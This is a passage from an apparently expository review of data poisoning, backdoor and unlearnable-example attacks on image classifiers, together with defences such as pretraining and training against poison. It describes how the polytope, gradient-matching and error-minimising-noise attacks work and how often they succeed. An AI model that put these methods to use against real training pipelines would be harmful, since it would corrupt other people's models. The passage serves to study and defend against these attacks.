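The optimiser's objective stops improving once the target is just inside the enclosed region, so the target often ends up near the edge, where a slightly different extractor may place it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixes every weight at 1/k, which puts the target at the centre. Removing the search for weights also cut the time for 4,000 rounds against frozen extractors from 1,002 minutes to 47. A slower version of the attack raised the average success rate by about 7 percentage points on frozen extractors and 27 when the victim fine-tuned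 every layer.

These attacks still depend on knowing a good deal about the victim. When the substitute networks and the victim's extractor had no training images in common, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. Bullseye polytope was also less effective under a tighter pixel limit. With five poisoned images, it succeeded 42.5% of the time at the usual limit of about 25 steps out of 255, but 4.5% of the time at about 2.5 steps. The dog-and-fish attack succeeded every time with a limit of 2 steps, but the attacker knew the extractor exactly and the images were far larger.

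Better extractors may even help this kind of attacker. Zhu and colleagues found that frozen networks that generalised better were more vulnerable. This is probably because such networks respond to new images much as the attacker's substitute networks do, so poison prepared on the substitutes still works. When the victim trained every layer, the pattern seemed to reverse, and poison aimed only at the last layer's features worked best on the weaker networks. This evidence about feature quality is tentative, because the comparison was not controlled and covered only eight victim networks that differ in many ways.

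### The attacks under common rules

These papers used different networks, classes and pixel limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the attacks under the same rules, with randomly chosen targets and pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. For CIFAR-10, the victim used a frozen feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained only a head on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch test, 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes, they pretrained the extractors on half of the classes and attacked them on the other half.

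The table gives success rates in percent. "Known" means the attacker had the victim's extractor, and "unseen" means the attacker prepared the images on a different one.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 head, known | CIFAR-10 head, unseen | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet head, known | TinyImageNet head, unseen | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
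| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | 26 | Not tested | Not tested | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

*Witches' Brew* uses *gradient matching*, which alters the poisoned images so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would. The hidden-trigger backdoor is a form of feature collision in which the attacker gives the poisoned image features that match those of a photo carrying the trigger.

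Poisoning works far more often when the attacker knows the extractor. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 85% and 100% of trials against a known extractor, but in about 10% against an unseen one. The unseen results are far below the roughly 50% that Zhu and colleagues reported, probably because the benchmark's attacker had a much tighter pixel limit and one substitute network instead of 18. For a popular public extractor, the "known" columns are more realistic.

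Feature collision can fail even when the classifier head has more weights than training images. In the CIFAR-10 test, a ten-class head on ResNet-18 has more than 5,000 weights for 2,500 images, and similar heads trained on clean data fitted 99.98% of their training images. But the attack succeeded only 22% of the time. With 250 poisoned images, a tenth of the data, it succeeded 93% of the time.

The from-scratch average for Witches' Brew combines very different results across networks. The attack worked in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the network the attacker had used, but in 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The TinyImageNet from-scratch figures come from only 25 trials, so the gap between 44% and 32% may be due to chance.

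### Does better training make the extractor safer?

Schwarzschild and colleagues also reproduced each attack's original test and changed one condition at a time. In the original tests, feature collision had a success rate of 92% and convex polytope 88%. They then pretrained the networks with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) and *data augmentation* (randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the training images), as is now usual. The success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%, or 12% according to the paper's appendix.

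The paper concludes that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison. That fits the results for convex polytope, which still had a 37% success rate with Adam and augmentation. It doesn't fit the results for feature collision, which had a slightly lower success rate with Adam and augmentation (42%) than with SGD.

These changes also raised the networks' clean accuracy, from 74% to 86% for the AlexNet used for feature collision and from 87% to 95% for ResNet-18. This is some of the best evidence that a better-trained network resists targeted poisoning, and it suggests the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' observation. The two may be compatible, because here the attacker had the victim's own network and didn't need poison made on substitute networks to work on it. But augmentation also teaches a network to give slightly altered images similar features, which could weaken the attacks even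 if the classes were no better separated.

Architecture mattered at least as much. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-18 cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 4% and that of the hidden-trigger backdoor from 69% to 18%. The clean-label backdoor fell only from 86% to 80%, so the benefit of ResNet-18 depends on the attack.

In one test, the success rate of convex polytope rose from 88% to 100% when the extractor had been pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. Indiscriminate attacks also tended to do more damage when the extractor had not learned the classes in question. But unfamiliar classes don't help every attack, since the success rate of feature collision fell to 16% with the CIFAR-100 extractor.

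All of these tests assume that the attacker has the exact photo the model will later classify. Just mirroring the target photo cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope from 88% to 40%. Photos of a real car or face also vary from one to the next. Aghakhani and colleagues partly solved this problem by targeting the average features of several photos of the same car. With five photos, their attack on frozen extractors worked on about half of the unseen viewing angles, 16 percentage points more than with one photo.

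### Training the extractor against poison

An engineer can also train the network to resist these attacks. *Adversarial training* usually prepares a network for altered test images by training it on images altered to fool it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts this method to prepare the network for altered training images.

At each step, the training procedure randomly splits the batch in two. One part, typically three quarters of the images, serves as the poison, and the rest serve as targets. A short poisoning attack alters the first part to make the current network misclassify the second. The network then trains on both parts with their correct labels, which repeatedly trains it to classify the targets correctly in the presence of poison.

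The table shows how several methods performed against the bullseye polytope attack on a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 1% of the head's training data and could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps.

| Training method | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 91.97% |
| Against poison, a quarter of each batch altered | 90% | 91.24% |
| Against poison, half altered | 70% | 89.83% |
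| Against poison, three quarters altered | 10% | 88.64% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8 steps | 5% | 77.80% |

The defence lowers accuracy by about 3 points and makes training take five times as long. Ordinary adversarial training protects about as well but lowers accuracy by 14 points. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 5% and 10% is one trial. The attacker knew about the defence and had the defended network's weights, which makes the result more convincing than a test against an unprepared attacker. Two methods of filtering out suspicious features stopped the same attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy, but Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images.

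They then trained a head normally on an extractor that had been trained against poison. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, so most of the protection came from the extractor. The poisoned images no longer clustered around the target, and the head classified those that came close as the target's class, despite their labels.

This protected extractor gives 88.66% clean accuracy, compared with 91.97% for the ordinary one, but the attack succeeds against it a fifth as often. An engineer who compared the two only by clean accuracy, the usual measure, would choose the ordinary extractor, against which the attack always succeeds.

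### Easy and hard targets

The risk to a particular image can differ greatly from the average success rate. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 photos of planes, with each of the nine other classes as the attacker's label, and repeated each attack eight times. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked all eight times for 59% of the image-label pairs, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

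Shafahi and colleagues had seen a smaller version of this in their watermarking attack, which worked on 70% of the airplanes the network was least sure about, compared with 53% of random ones. Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict it without running any attack. Their main measure is *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA), which is how often clean networks classify the image correctly over the whole course of training:

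$$\mathrm{EPA}(x_t)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{h_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\} .$$

Here h_{m,n} is the m-th network after n epochs, and y_t is the correct label. The paper used 100 networks and 40 epochs. An image that every network classifies correctly from early in training has an EPA near 1.

For networks trained from scratch, gradient matching worked on 47% of attempts against the 50 plane images with the highest EPA and 94% against the 50 with the lowest. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because clean networks often misclassify some of the low-EPA images anyway. The frozen-extractor test is fairer, since it included only images that every clean head classified correctly at the end of training. It also used the head's confidence in the correct class instead of the count of correct predictions.

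| Attack on a frozen extractor | Success on the hardest targets | Success on the easiest targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

Some images that a clean head classifies correctly are much harder to attack than others. But the bullseye polytope attack still succeeded on half of the hardest ones, so even a target that the head learns easily and consistently isn't safe from an attacker who knows the extractor.

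The network's final confidence can't replace its training history for judging how vulnerable a target is. In one comparison, average final confidence was nearly the same for the harder planes (99.85%) and the easier ones (99.99%), but the attack succeeded on 47% of the harder ones and 91% of the easier ones. Poisoning 5% of the data made hard targets only about as vulnerable (73% success) as easy targets were with 0.1% poisoned (70%).

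EPA predicts attack success much better for images with very high or very low scores than for those in between. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching. EPA also does not account for which wrong label the attacker wants. To compare labels, Xu and colleagues measure the smallest single gradient step on a clean network's weights that would produce each one. When they compared the easiest and hardest label for each CIFAR-10 class, this measure correctly predicted which was easier to induce for eight of the ten classes.

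On TinyImageNet, EPA did not reliably identify which targets were easy to poison. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the targets classified as hard by EPA and only 25% of those classified as easy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and the networks' predictions during training are noisy. They recommend that defenders give the most vulnerable images extra protection, such as manual inspection or a proof that limited poisoning cannot change the prediction. On a data set like TinyImageNet, though, defenders who rely on EPA could protect the wrong images.

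## What changes when the network learns its features from the poisoned data?

When a network is fine-tuned or trained from scratch, poisoned data can change its features as well as its head. This can help the victim, as when the early layers moved a poisoned frog image back towards the other frogs. But the network can also change its features to fit errors. A deeper architecture or longer training can strengthen both effects, so neither is automatically safer.

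Most of what researchers know about this comes from studies of *label noise*, where the images are normal but some of the labels are wrong. These studies usually corrupt 20–80% of the labels, far more than an attacker could expect to control, and flipping 3% of the labels barely affects networks. But label noise is useful for studying how networks learn from bad data, because the experimenter knows exactly which labels are wrong.

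### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

A large network can fit any set of labels, even random ones, but it fits some faster than others. *ChronoSelect* (2025) credits Arpit and colleagues with finding that networks first learn simple patterns from correctly labelled images and only later fit the wrong labels.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that this happens in a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial images. Each image has two patches. One holds the signal, a fixed pattern μ multiplied by the true class y (+1 or −1). The other holds a random pattern ξ that is unique to the image. Leaving out constants, one step of gradient descent pushes the weights by

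$$\text{along } \mu:\;\sum_i g_i\,y_i\tilde y_i \qquad\qquad \text{along } \xi_i:\; g_i\,\tilde y_i ,$$

where ỹ is the label in the training set, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is large when the network does not yet fit that label.

The product yỹ is +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images have wrong labels. At the start, all g values are about equal, so the 800 correctly labelled images push the network towards the signal and the other 200 push against it, a net push of 600. Only one image pushes along each random pattern. The network therefore learns the signal and soon predicts the true class of every training image, including the mislabelled ones. After that, g is small for the 800 correctly labelled images but still large for the other 200. Further training mostly strengthens the random patterns of the mislabelled images, until the network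 predicts the wrong labels assigned to some of them.

Stopping before this second stage keeps the test error low. If training continues until the loss is almost zero, the test error is at least half the share of flipped labels, or 10% in this example. That figure depends on an unusual test set, in which every image reuses a random pattern from the training set with new noise added. The reused patterns stand in for coincidental features, like backgrounds, that recur in real photos.

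Engineers use the delay in two ways. *Early stopping* ends training before the network memorises many errors. *Small-loss selection* keeps only the images with a low training loss, because their labels are more likely to be correct, but it can fail when only the head trains. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested small-loss selection on medical images with large frozen extractors and found that the loss distributions for correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53–61%, too much for the method to work.

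### Pretraining before the wrong labels

Longer training on wrong labels eventually raises the test error, but longer pretraining without those labels can improve the features. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, pretrained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned all its layers on CIFAR images after replacing some of the labels at random. They repeated this at 11 levels of corruption, from none to completely random labels, and measured the area under the error curve, roughly the average error across those levels.

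Pretraining cut this average error from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. It still helped when Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, with an average error of 14.5%. Unfamiliar classes did much more harm in the truck-and-ship experiment, but those extractors had trained on only eight other classes. The ImageNet network still had 847, which probably gave it more general features.

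Pretraining also reduced the need for trusted labels. With a method that uses a small trusted set to correct for label noise, a pretrained network with 5% trusted labels had an average error of 7.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.5% for a network trained from scratch with 10% trusted labels.

However, the networks trained from scratch spent 100 epochs on the wrong labels, while the pretrained ones spent only 10, at a much lower learning rate. Some of the benefit of pretraining may therefore come from having less time to memorise the errors. Hendrycks and colleagues showed that training from scratch for longer makes the results worse, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

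In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) trained every network for 10 epochs on the wrong labels. Some of their ResNet-18 networks started from ImageNet weights. Others had first trained for 100 epochs on the CIFAR-10 images themselves by contrastive learning, which the wrong labels could not affect because it uses no labels. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

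| Share of wrong labels | From scratch | ImageNet pretraining | Contrastive pretraining on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

With 20% wrong labels, error rose by 2.9 points for the network trained from scratch and by 2.2 points for each pretrained network. Most of the pretrained networks' lead at that level comes from their higher clean accuracy. With 60% wrong labels, error rose by 23.8 points for the network trained from scratch, 15.4 for the one with ImageNet weights and 11.1 for the one with contrastive pretraining. Pretraining therefore limits the damage mainly at noise levels far above a normal poisoning budget.

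Ten epochs of contrastive pretraining gave much of the benefit, and the gains began to level off after about 50. When Szczecina and colleagues then trained on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with 60% wrong labels, the network trained from scratch peaked and then got sharply worse. The pretrained network also began to overfit, but more slowly.

Pretraining helps less with human labeling errors. In a version of CIFAR-10 where human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong, contrastive pretraining raised accuracy by 6 points, compared with nearly 10 for random errors at the same rate. This is probably because people confuse similar-looking classes, which makes their errors easier to learn. Pretraining on images very different from the target data may not help at all. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) found that pretraining on ImageNet gave no gain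 on PatchCamelyon, the dataset of tissue scans on which poisoned heads also lost the most accuracy.

Szczecina and colleagues also used vision transformers to compare frozen and trainable extractors on the EuroSAT satellite image dataset. The last three columns give accuracy and the loss of accuracy in points.

| Training method | No wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 90.0% | 83.2% | 6.8 |
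| Fine-tuning all layers from DINOv2 weights | 96.8% | 92.9% | 3.8 |
| Head on frozen DINOv2 weights | 94.4% | 92.6% | 1.9 |

Freezing the extractor halved the damage compared with fine-tuning but lowered clean accuracy, so the two methods ended up almost equal. At lower noise levels, fine-tuning was better.

None of these experiments used carefully optimised poison, and clean pretraining doesn't protect fine-tuned networks from every attack, as MetaPoison showed.

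### Why contrastive features resist random errors

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, start with the simpler case of a linear head on frozen features. Let F be a matrix with one row of features for each of n training images. A *singular value decomposition* breaks F into separate patterns. Each pattern u assigns one number to every training image, and its singular value σ measures how strongly the features express it. If the head trains on squared error with a penalty β on large weights, its outputs on the training images are

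$$F\hat W=\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\beta}\;u_i u_i^\top \hat Y ,$$

where Ŷ holds the given labels, some of them wrong. The fraction is close to 1 when σ² is much larger than β, and close to 0 when it is much smaller. The head therefore reproduces the part of the labels that matches strong patterns and mostly ignores the rest.

Xue and colleagues prove that contrastive learning produces one large singular value for each *subclass*, such as apples within the class "fruit", and that the rest are small. The proof assumes that altered copies of images from one subclass resemble each other and differ clearly from those of other subclasses. Correct labels are the same throughout a subclass, so they match the strong patterns, which are those with large singular values. Random label errors vary from image to image, so they spread over all n patterns. With 50,000 images and ten subclasses,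 only about 0.02% of the variation in these errors falls on the strong patterns.

In effect, the head gives every image in a subclass the most common label there. Suppose 600 of 1,000 dog photos have wrong labels, spread evenly over nine other classes. "Dog" still has 400 labels, and each other class has about 67, so the head predicts "dog" for all 1,000 photos. With ten equal classes and ideal features, the head predicts correctly until 90% of the labels are wrong. If all the wrong labels are "cat", it predicts correctly only until half are wrong.

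An attacker who controls a few percent of the data couldn't outnumber the correct labels in every class this way. But this argument may not hold for crafted images with extreme features, which could add a strong pattern that the head would fit. Lu and colleagues badly damaged heads on contrastive extractors by writing poisoned features directly.

For fine-tuning, Xue and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the *Jacobian*, the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The Jacobian plays the role of F early in training, when the network behaves almost like a linear model. They compared a pretrained ResNet-32 with a randomly initialised one. Pretraining hardly changed how well the Jacobian's strong patterns matched the correct labels, but it greatly shrank the small singular values, and the pretrained network took much longer to fit the wrong labels.

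With 80% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning after contrastive pretraining reached 72.0% accuracy, while the best of 11 methods designed for noisy labels reached 69.5% without pretraining. With 20% wrong labels, the best of those methods reached 90.6%, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning after pretraining.

A larger network was more accurate despite its greater capacity to memorise wrong labels. When Xue and colleagues replaced ResNet-32 with ResNet-34, which has 46 times as many weights, accuracy with 80% wrong labels rose from 74.8% to 90.8%. Both networks had contrastive pretraining and used *mixup*, which trains on blends of images and labels. Without each network's accuracy when trained on clean labels, though, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from greater resistance to wrong labels.

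### Good features under a bad head

A network can make bad predictions and still have useful features. To test for this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured *predictive power* in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* Predictive power is the accuracy of a new linear head trained on the network's features with a small set of correct labels. This is the usual test of representation quality, but they applied it after training the network on bad data instead of before.

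The study compared a four-layer network without convolutions (an MLP), a nine-layer convolutional network and an 18-layer ResNet. In the main comparison, all three trained until they fitted nearly all the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the convolutional networks learned better features than the MLP did at most noise levels.

A network trained on poisoned labels can learn useful features and still classify almost every image wrongly. In one CIFAR-100 test, Li and colleagues changed 80% of the labels to the next class in the list and trained a ResNet with DivideMix, a method that treats suspicious labels as missing. The network classified only 0.2% of the test images correctly, because most training images in each class had the label of the same wrong class. A new head on the same features reached 76.1%, so the features still separated the classes, and the errors came mostly from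 matching those classes to the wrong labels.

Li and colleagues explain the differences by how well an architecture suits the true task compared with the pattern in the wrong labels. To test this, they placed a pink pixel in each CIFAR-10 image and used the pixel's position as the correct class. The wrong labels instead gave the class of the object in the picture, which a convolutional network learns easily. When 75% of the labels were wrong and the networks were trained with DivideMix, a new head trained on the MLP's features reached 100% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on the convolutional network's features.

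The architecture that works better on ordinary photos therefore did much worse here. This matters for poisoning because an attacker's errors, unlike random mistakes, can be tailored to the victim's architecture.

### Separability scores for whole networks

When Suya and colleagues applied Sep/SD and Sep/Size to whole networks, the scores wrongly favoured ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 over a small CNN on MNIST. The scores worked better when the two networks were similar. The researchers scored each data set by its closest pair of classes, because comparing one class with all the others combined had made CIFAR-10 look about as separable as MNIST. But a small network classified about 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and over 99% of MNIST images.

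The table compares these scores with published attack results at a 3% budget.

| Data set and network | Attack | Error increase, in points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNN | TGDA | 1.1 | 4.58 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | TGDA | 4.3 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, small CNN | Gradient Canceling | 9.6 | 4.58 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gradient Canceling | 13.7 | 6.36 | 0.24 |

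Each comparison has only two data sets, so the correct ranking for the small CNNs could easily be luck.

ResNet-18 may have failed because its features changed during poisoned training. Szczecina and colleagues saw such a change when training with wrong labels. They measured it with the *silhouette score*, which is higher when classes form compact, separate clusters. After fine-tuning on correct labels, the network with ImageNet weights scored 0.37 and the one with contrastive pretraining scored 0.33. With 60% wrong labels, the ImageNet network fell to 0.13 and the contrastive one to 0.27. Someone choosing between them by their scores after clean training would have picked the network whose features degraded more.

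Sep/Size has another weakness here because Suya and colleagues based the constraint set on the range of clean features, while the attacks changed pixels, which may produce features in a very different range. They also point out that the attacks may be closer to the worst case on one network than on the other, which would make the error increases misleading too.

### Backdoors are often quick to learn

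Random wrong labels are slow to learn because they share no simple pattern, whereas a backdoor gives the network one, the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (2024) tracked the training loss of a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 under three backdoor attacks. In most cases the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, especially when more of the data was poisoned or the trigger was stronger. In those cases, early stopping would end training after the network had learned the backdoor.

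The small patch from BadNets was an exception. The network learned it more slowly than the clean images, possibly because random changes to the training images disrupted the patch, but the backdoor still worked well after training.

Architecture affects backdoors too, but no type of network is consistently safest. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) compared ResNet-50 with two versions of NasNet, a network designed by automated search. Attack success varied widely with the architecture, the trigger and the *regularisation* (extra terms or steps that discourage overfitting). Regularisation usually weakened the backdoor, but some forms had no effect or slightly strengthened it. Training for a few more epochs on a small set of clean images made the backdoor ineffective without reducing ordinary accuracy.

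In *BackdoorBench*, the older VGG19 network generally resisted attacks with image-specific or warped triggers better than a ResNet-18 variant and ConvNeXt, but it was especially vulnerable to the fixed BadNets patch. Unlike the other two, VGG19 has no *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. These connections may help a trigger's signal reach the last layers, though *BackdoorBench* presents this as a preliminary idea.

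*BadVim* (2024) compared two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and MambaOut-t, with the small vision transformer DeiT-t and with Vim-t, which processes image patches as a sequence but uses a different mechanism from a transformer's. Vim-t was about as robust as DeiT-t and more robust than ResNet-18, but MambaOut-t was usually the most robust. Since MambaOut-t is convolutional, the results don't favour transformers as a group. The ranking also changed with the data, and on ImageNet Vim-t was less robust than both DeiT-t and MambaOut-t.

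Some backdoor defences work better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and others work worse. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, found that tools for locating the image regions behind a prediction highlight the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. Blocking the highlighted region at test time greatly reduced attack success. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) found that even removing a few random patches from a test image greatly weakened patch triggers in a transformer, but had much less effect in convolutional networks. Removing patches was less effective against triggers spread over the whole image. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that defences designed for convolutional networks perform significantly worse on transformers. An engineer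 who switches to a transformer for its better features may therefore also need to replace the backdoor defence.

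## Can pretrained networks learn from images altered to be unlearnable?

Adding easily learned noise to every training image can make a network learn the noise instead of the objects in the photos. Images altered this way are called unlearnable examples. They exploit the same weakness as backdoor triggers, which are also often easier to learn than the objects. A pretrained network already has features that separate many kinds of object, so in most tests it learns far more from altered images than a network with random starting weights does. Newer kinds of noise remove much of this advantage.

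### How error-minimising noise works

To make *error-minimising noise*, Huang and colleagues optimise a network and the noise together, both towards a low training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta).$$

Here δ_i is the noise added to image i, within the usual limit of 8 steps out of 255. Huang and colleagues first train a ResNet-18 for a few steps on the images with their current noise. They then hold the weights fixed and adjust each altered image x′ several times by

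$$x'\;\leftarrow\;\Pi\big(x'-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(x',y;\theta)\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π trims any change that exceeds the limit. Evasion attacks use the same step with a plus sign, which raises the loss. The two stages alternate until the network makes very few errors on the altered images. Huang and colleagues keep the training stage short, presumably so that the noise lowers the loss before the network can learn the objects.

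An example with a low loss barely changes the head's weights, because the update is proportional to the error in the predicted probabilities. Suppose a network gives an ordinary frog photo a 40% probability of being a frog. Before scaling by the learning rate, the update to the "frog" weights is 0.6 times the feature vector. If added noise raises the probability to 99%, the update shrinks to 0.01 times the feature vector, and the network learns almost nothing from the frog itself. The test images don't contain the noise, so a network that relies on it classifies them poorly.

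The noise can differ from image to image (*sample-wise*) or be the same for every image in a class (*class-wise*). Class-wise noise is stronger. On 100 ImageNet classes, it cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%. It also takes less computation, but the repeated pattern is easier to discover and remove.

Even sample-wise noise usually contains a simple pattern for each class. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) subtracted the clean CIFAR-10 images from the altered ones and trained a linear classifier on the noise alone. For most kinds of noise, it fitted essentially all the training labels, compared with 54% for clean images. *Autoregressive noise*, in which a class-specific rule computes each pixel from its neighbours, was the exception at 40%. Convolutional networks still learn it easily because their small filters can detect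 such local rules, so how simple a pattern is depends partly on the network.

### The noise has to be learned first

The noise works only if the network learns it before it learns the objects. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on 25 differently altered versions of CIFAR-10. For each version, they recorded how many epochs the training loss took to fall below 0.5 and the highest test accuracy reached in 100 epochs. The faster the loss fell, the lower that accuracy tended to be.

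| Noise | Highest accuracy during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 33.2% | 19.2% |
| Error-maximising, sample-wise | 57.3% | 8.2% |
| A random value for every pixel, class-wise | 66.6% | 11.6% |
| Four squares of random colour, class-wise | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The error-maximising noise gave the lowest final accuracy of these four, but the classifier trained on it was seven times as accurate at epoch 8 as at the end of training. An engineer would need some clean test images to know when to stop. Four coloured squares, which need no optimisation, gave the lowest peak accuracy of all 25 versions.

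In these experiments, the network started from random weights and had to learn both the noise and the objects. A pretrained network already has features for the objects, so the noise may no longer be the quickest way to lower the loss.

### Starting from pretrained weights

Lu and colleagues saw this effect in 2024, when they compared three ways of training on CIFAR-10 images with sample-wise error-minimising noise. The pretrained networks were the two contrastive extractors from their small-budget attacks, a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Each cell gives the accuracy after training on clean images, followed by the accuracy after training on altered images instead.

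| Training method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 94.8%, 19.9% | 94.4%, 18.9% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 95.2%, 68.8% | 95.1%, 66.1% |
| Head on a frozen extractor | 89.7%, 82.2% | 93.0%, 85.2% |

Pretraining barely changed clean accuracy but recovered nearly 50 points of the accuracy lost by training on the altered images. Freezing the feature extractor helped further. Adding noise to all 50,000 images lowered the ResNet-18 head's accuracy by 7.6 points, not much more than the 6.3 points by which 1,500 images made with feature matching had lowered it.

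In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of noise on a ResNet-18, this time fine-tuning all layers from ImageNet weights. With clean CIFAR-10 images, the network reached 84.1% accuracy.

| Noise | From scratch | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.2% | 74.5% |
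| Linearly separable patterns | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| Game-theoretic | 13.3% | 23.2% |

The noise that worked best against networks trained from scratch had almost no effect on the pretrained network. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) attributes that noise's strength to its class patterns, which are easier to separate than those of error-minimising noise. That advantage seems to matter much less when the network already has good features for recognising the objects. Game-theoretic noise, which comes from a network trained to generate it, succeeded against ResNet-18, but that result isn't general, since a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.4% accuracy on it.

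The clean accuracy of 84.1% is low for a pretrained network, and about 11 points below what a ResNet-18 normally reaches when trained from scratch. The low learning rate of 0.001 may be the reason, and it may also have made the network slower to learn the noise. The from-scratch figures for error-minimising noise are identical to those Huang and colleagues published for class-wise noise, so the two columns may not come from matched training runs.

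Better evidence that the weights matter comes from Li and colleagues, who replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, one at a time. Accuracy on clean test images fell steadily as they replaced more layers. They also found that, on images with error-minimising noise, the pretrained network's weights moved about as far during training as they did on clean images, while those of a network trained from scratch moved much less. The pretrained network's training and test accuracy rose together, which suggests that it was learning the objects and not only the noise.

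The benefit of pretraining depends on the data used for it. With CIFAR-100 weights, a ResNet-18 reached 48.6% on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise and 82.3% on transferable unlearnable examples. With weights from SVHN, a set of house-number photos, it reached only 28.3% and 49.0%. ImageNet weights also helped less with house numbers, where the same two kinds of noise held accuracy to 37.6% and 41.2%, compared with 91.0% for clean images. Unfamiliar classes had a similar effect in the truck-and-ship experiment. But some other kinds of noise failed to prevent learning on house numbers, so the relevance of the pretraining data isn't the only factor.

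Pretrained vision transformers resisted the noise better than the convolutional networks did. At least one exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with transferable unlearnable examples, and at least one exceeded 80% on CIFAR-100 with game-theoretic noise. Li and colleagues credit the transformers' richer pretrained features. But the noise was generated with a ResNet-18, so some of it may not have transferred to a very different architecture.

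Pretrained networks also gain from altered images when only some of the data is clean. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 67.6% accuracy when trained on only a clean 10% of CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues added the other 90%, altered with error-minimising noise, accuracy rose to 77.3%.

### Early layers as a filter

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested which pretrained layers provide the resistance. They loaded pretrained weights into a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers, then froze some blocks and trained the others on altered CIFAR-10 images. NTGA and SHR in the table are two other published kinds of noise.

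| Training images | From scratch | First two blocks frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.4% | 90.5% | 93.4% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.5% | 64.9% | 43.2% |
| NTGA | 11.8% | 67.1% | 14.6% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.3% | 45.8% | 24.8% |
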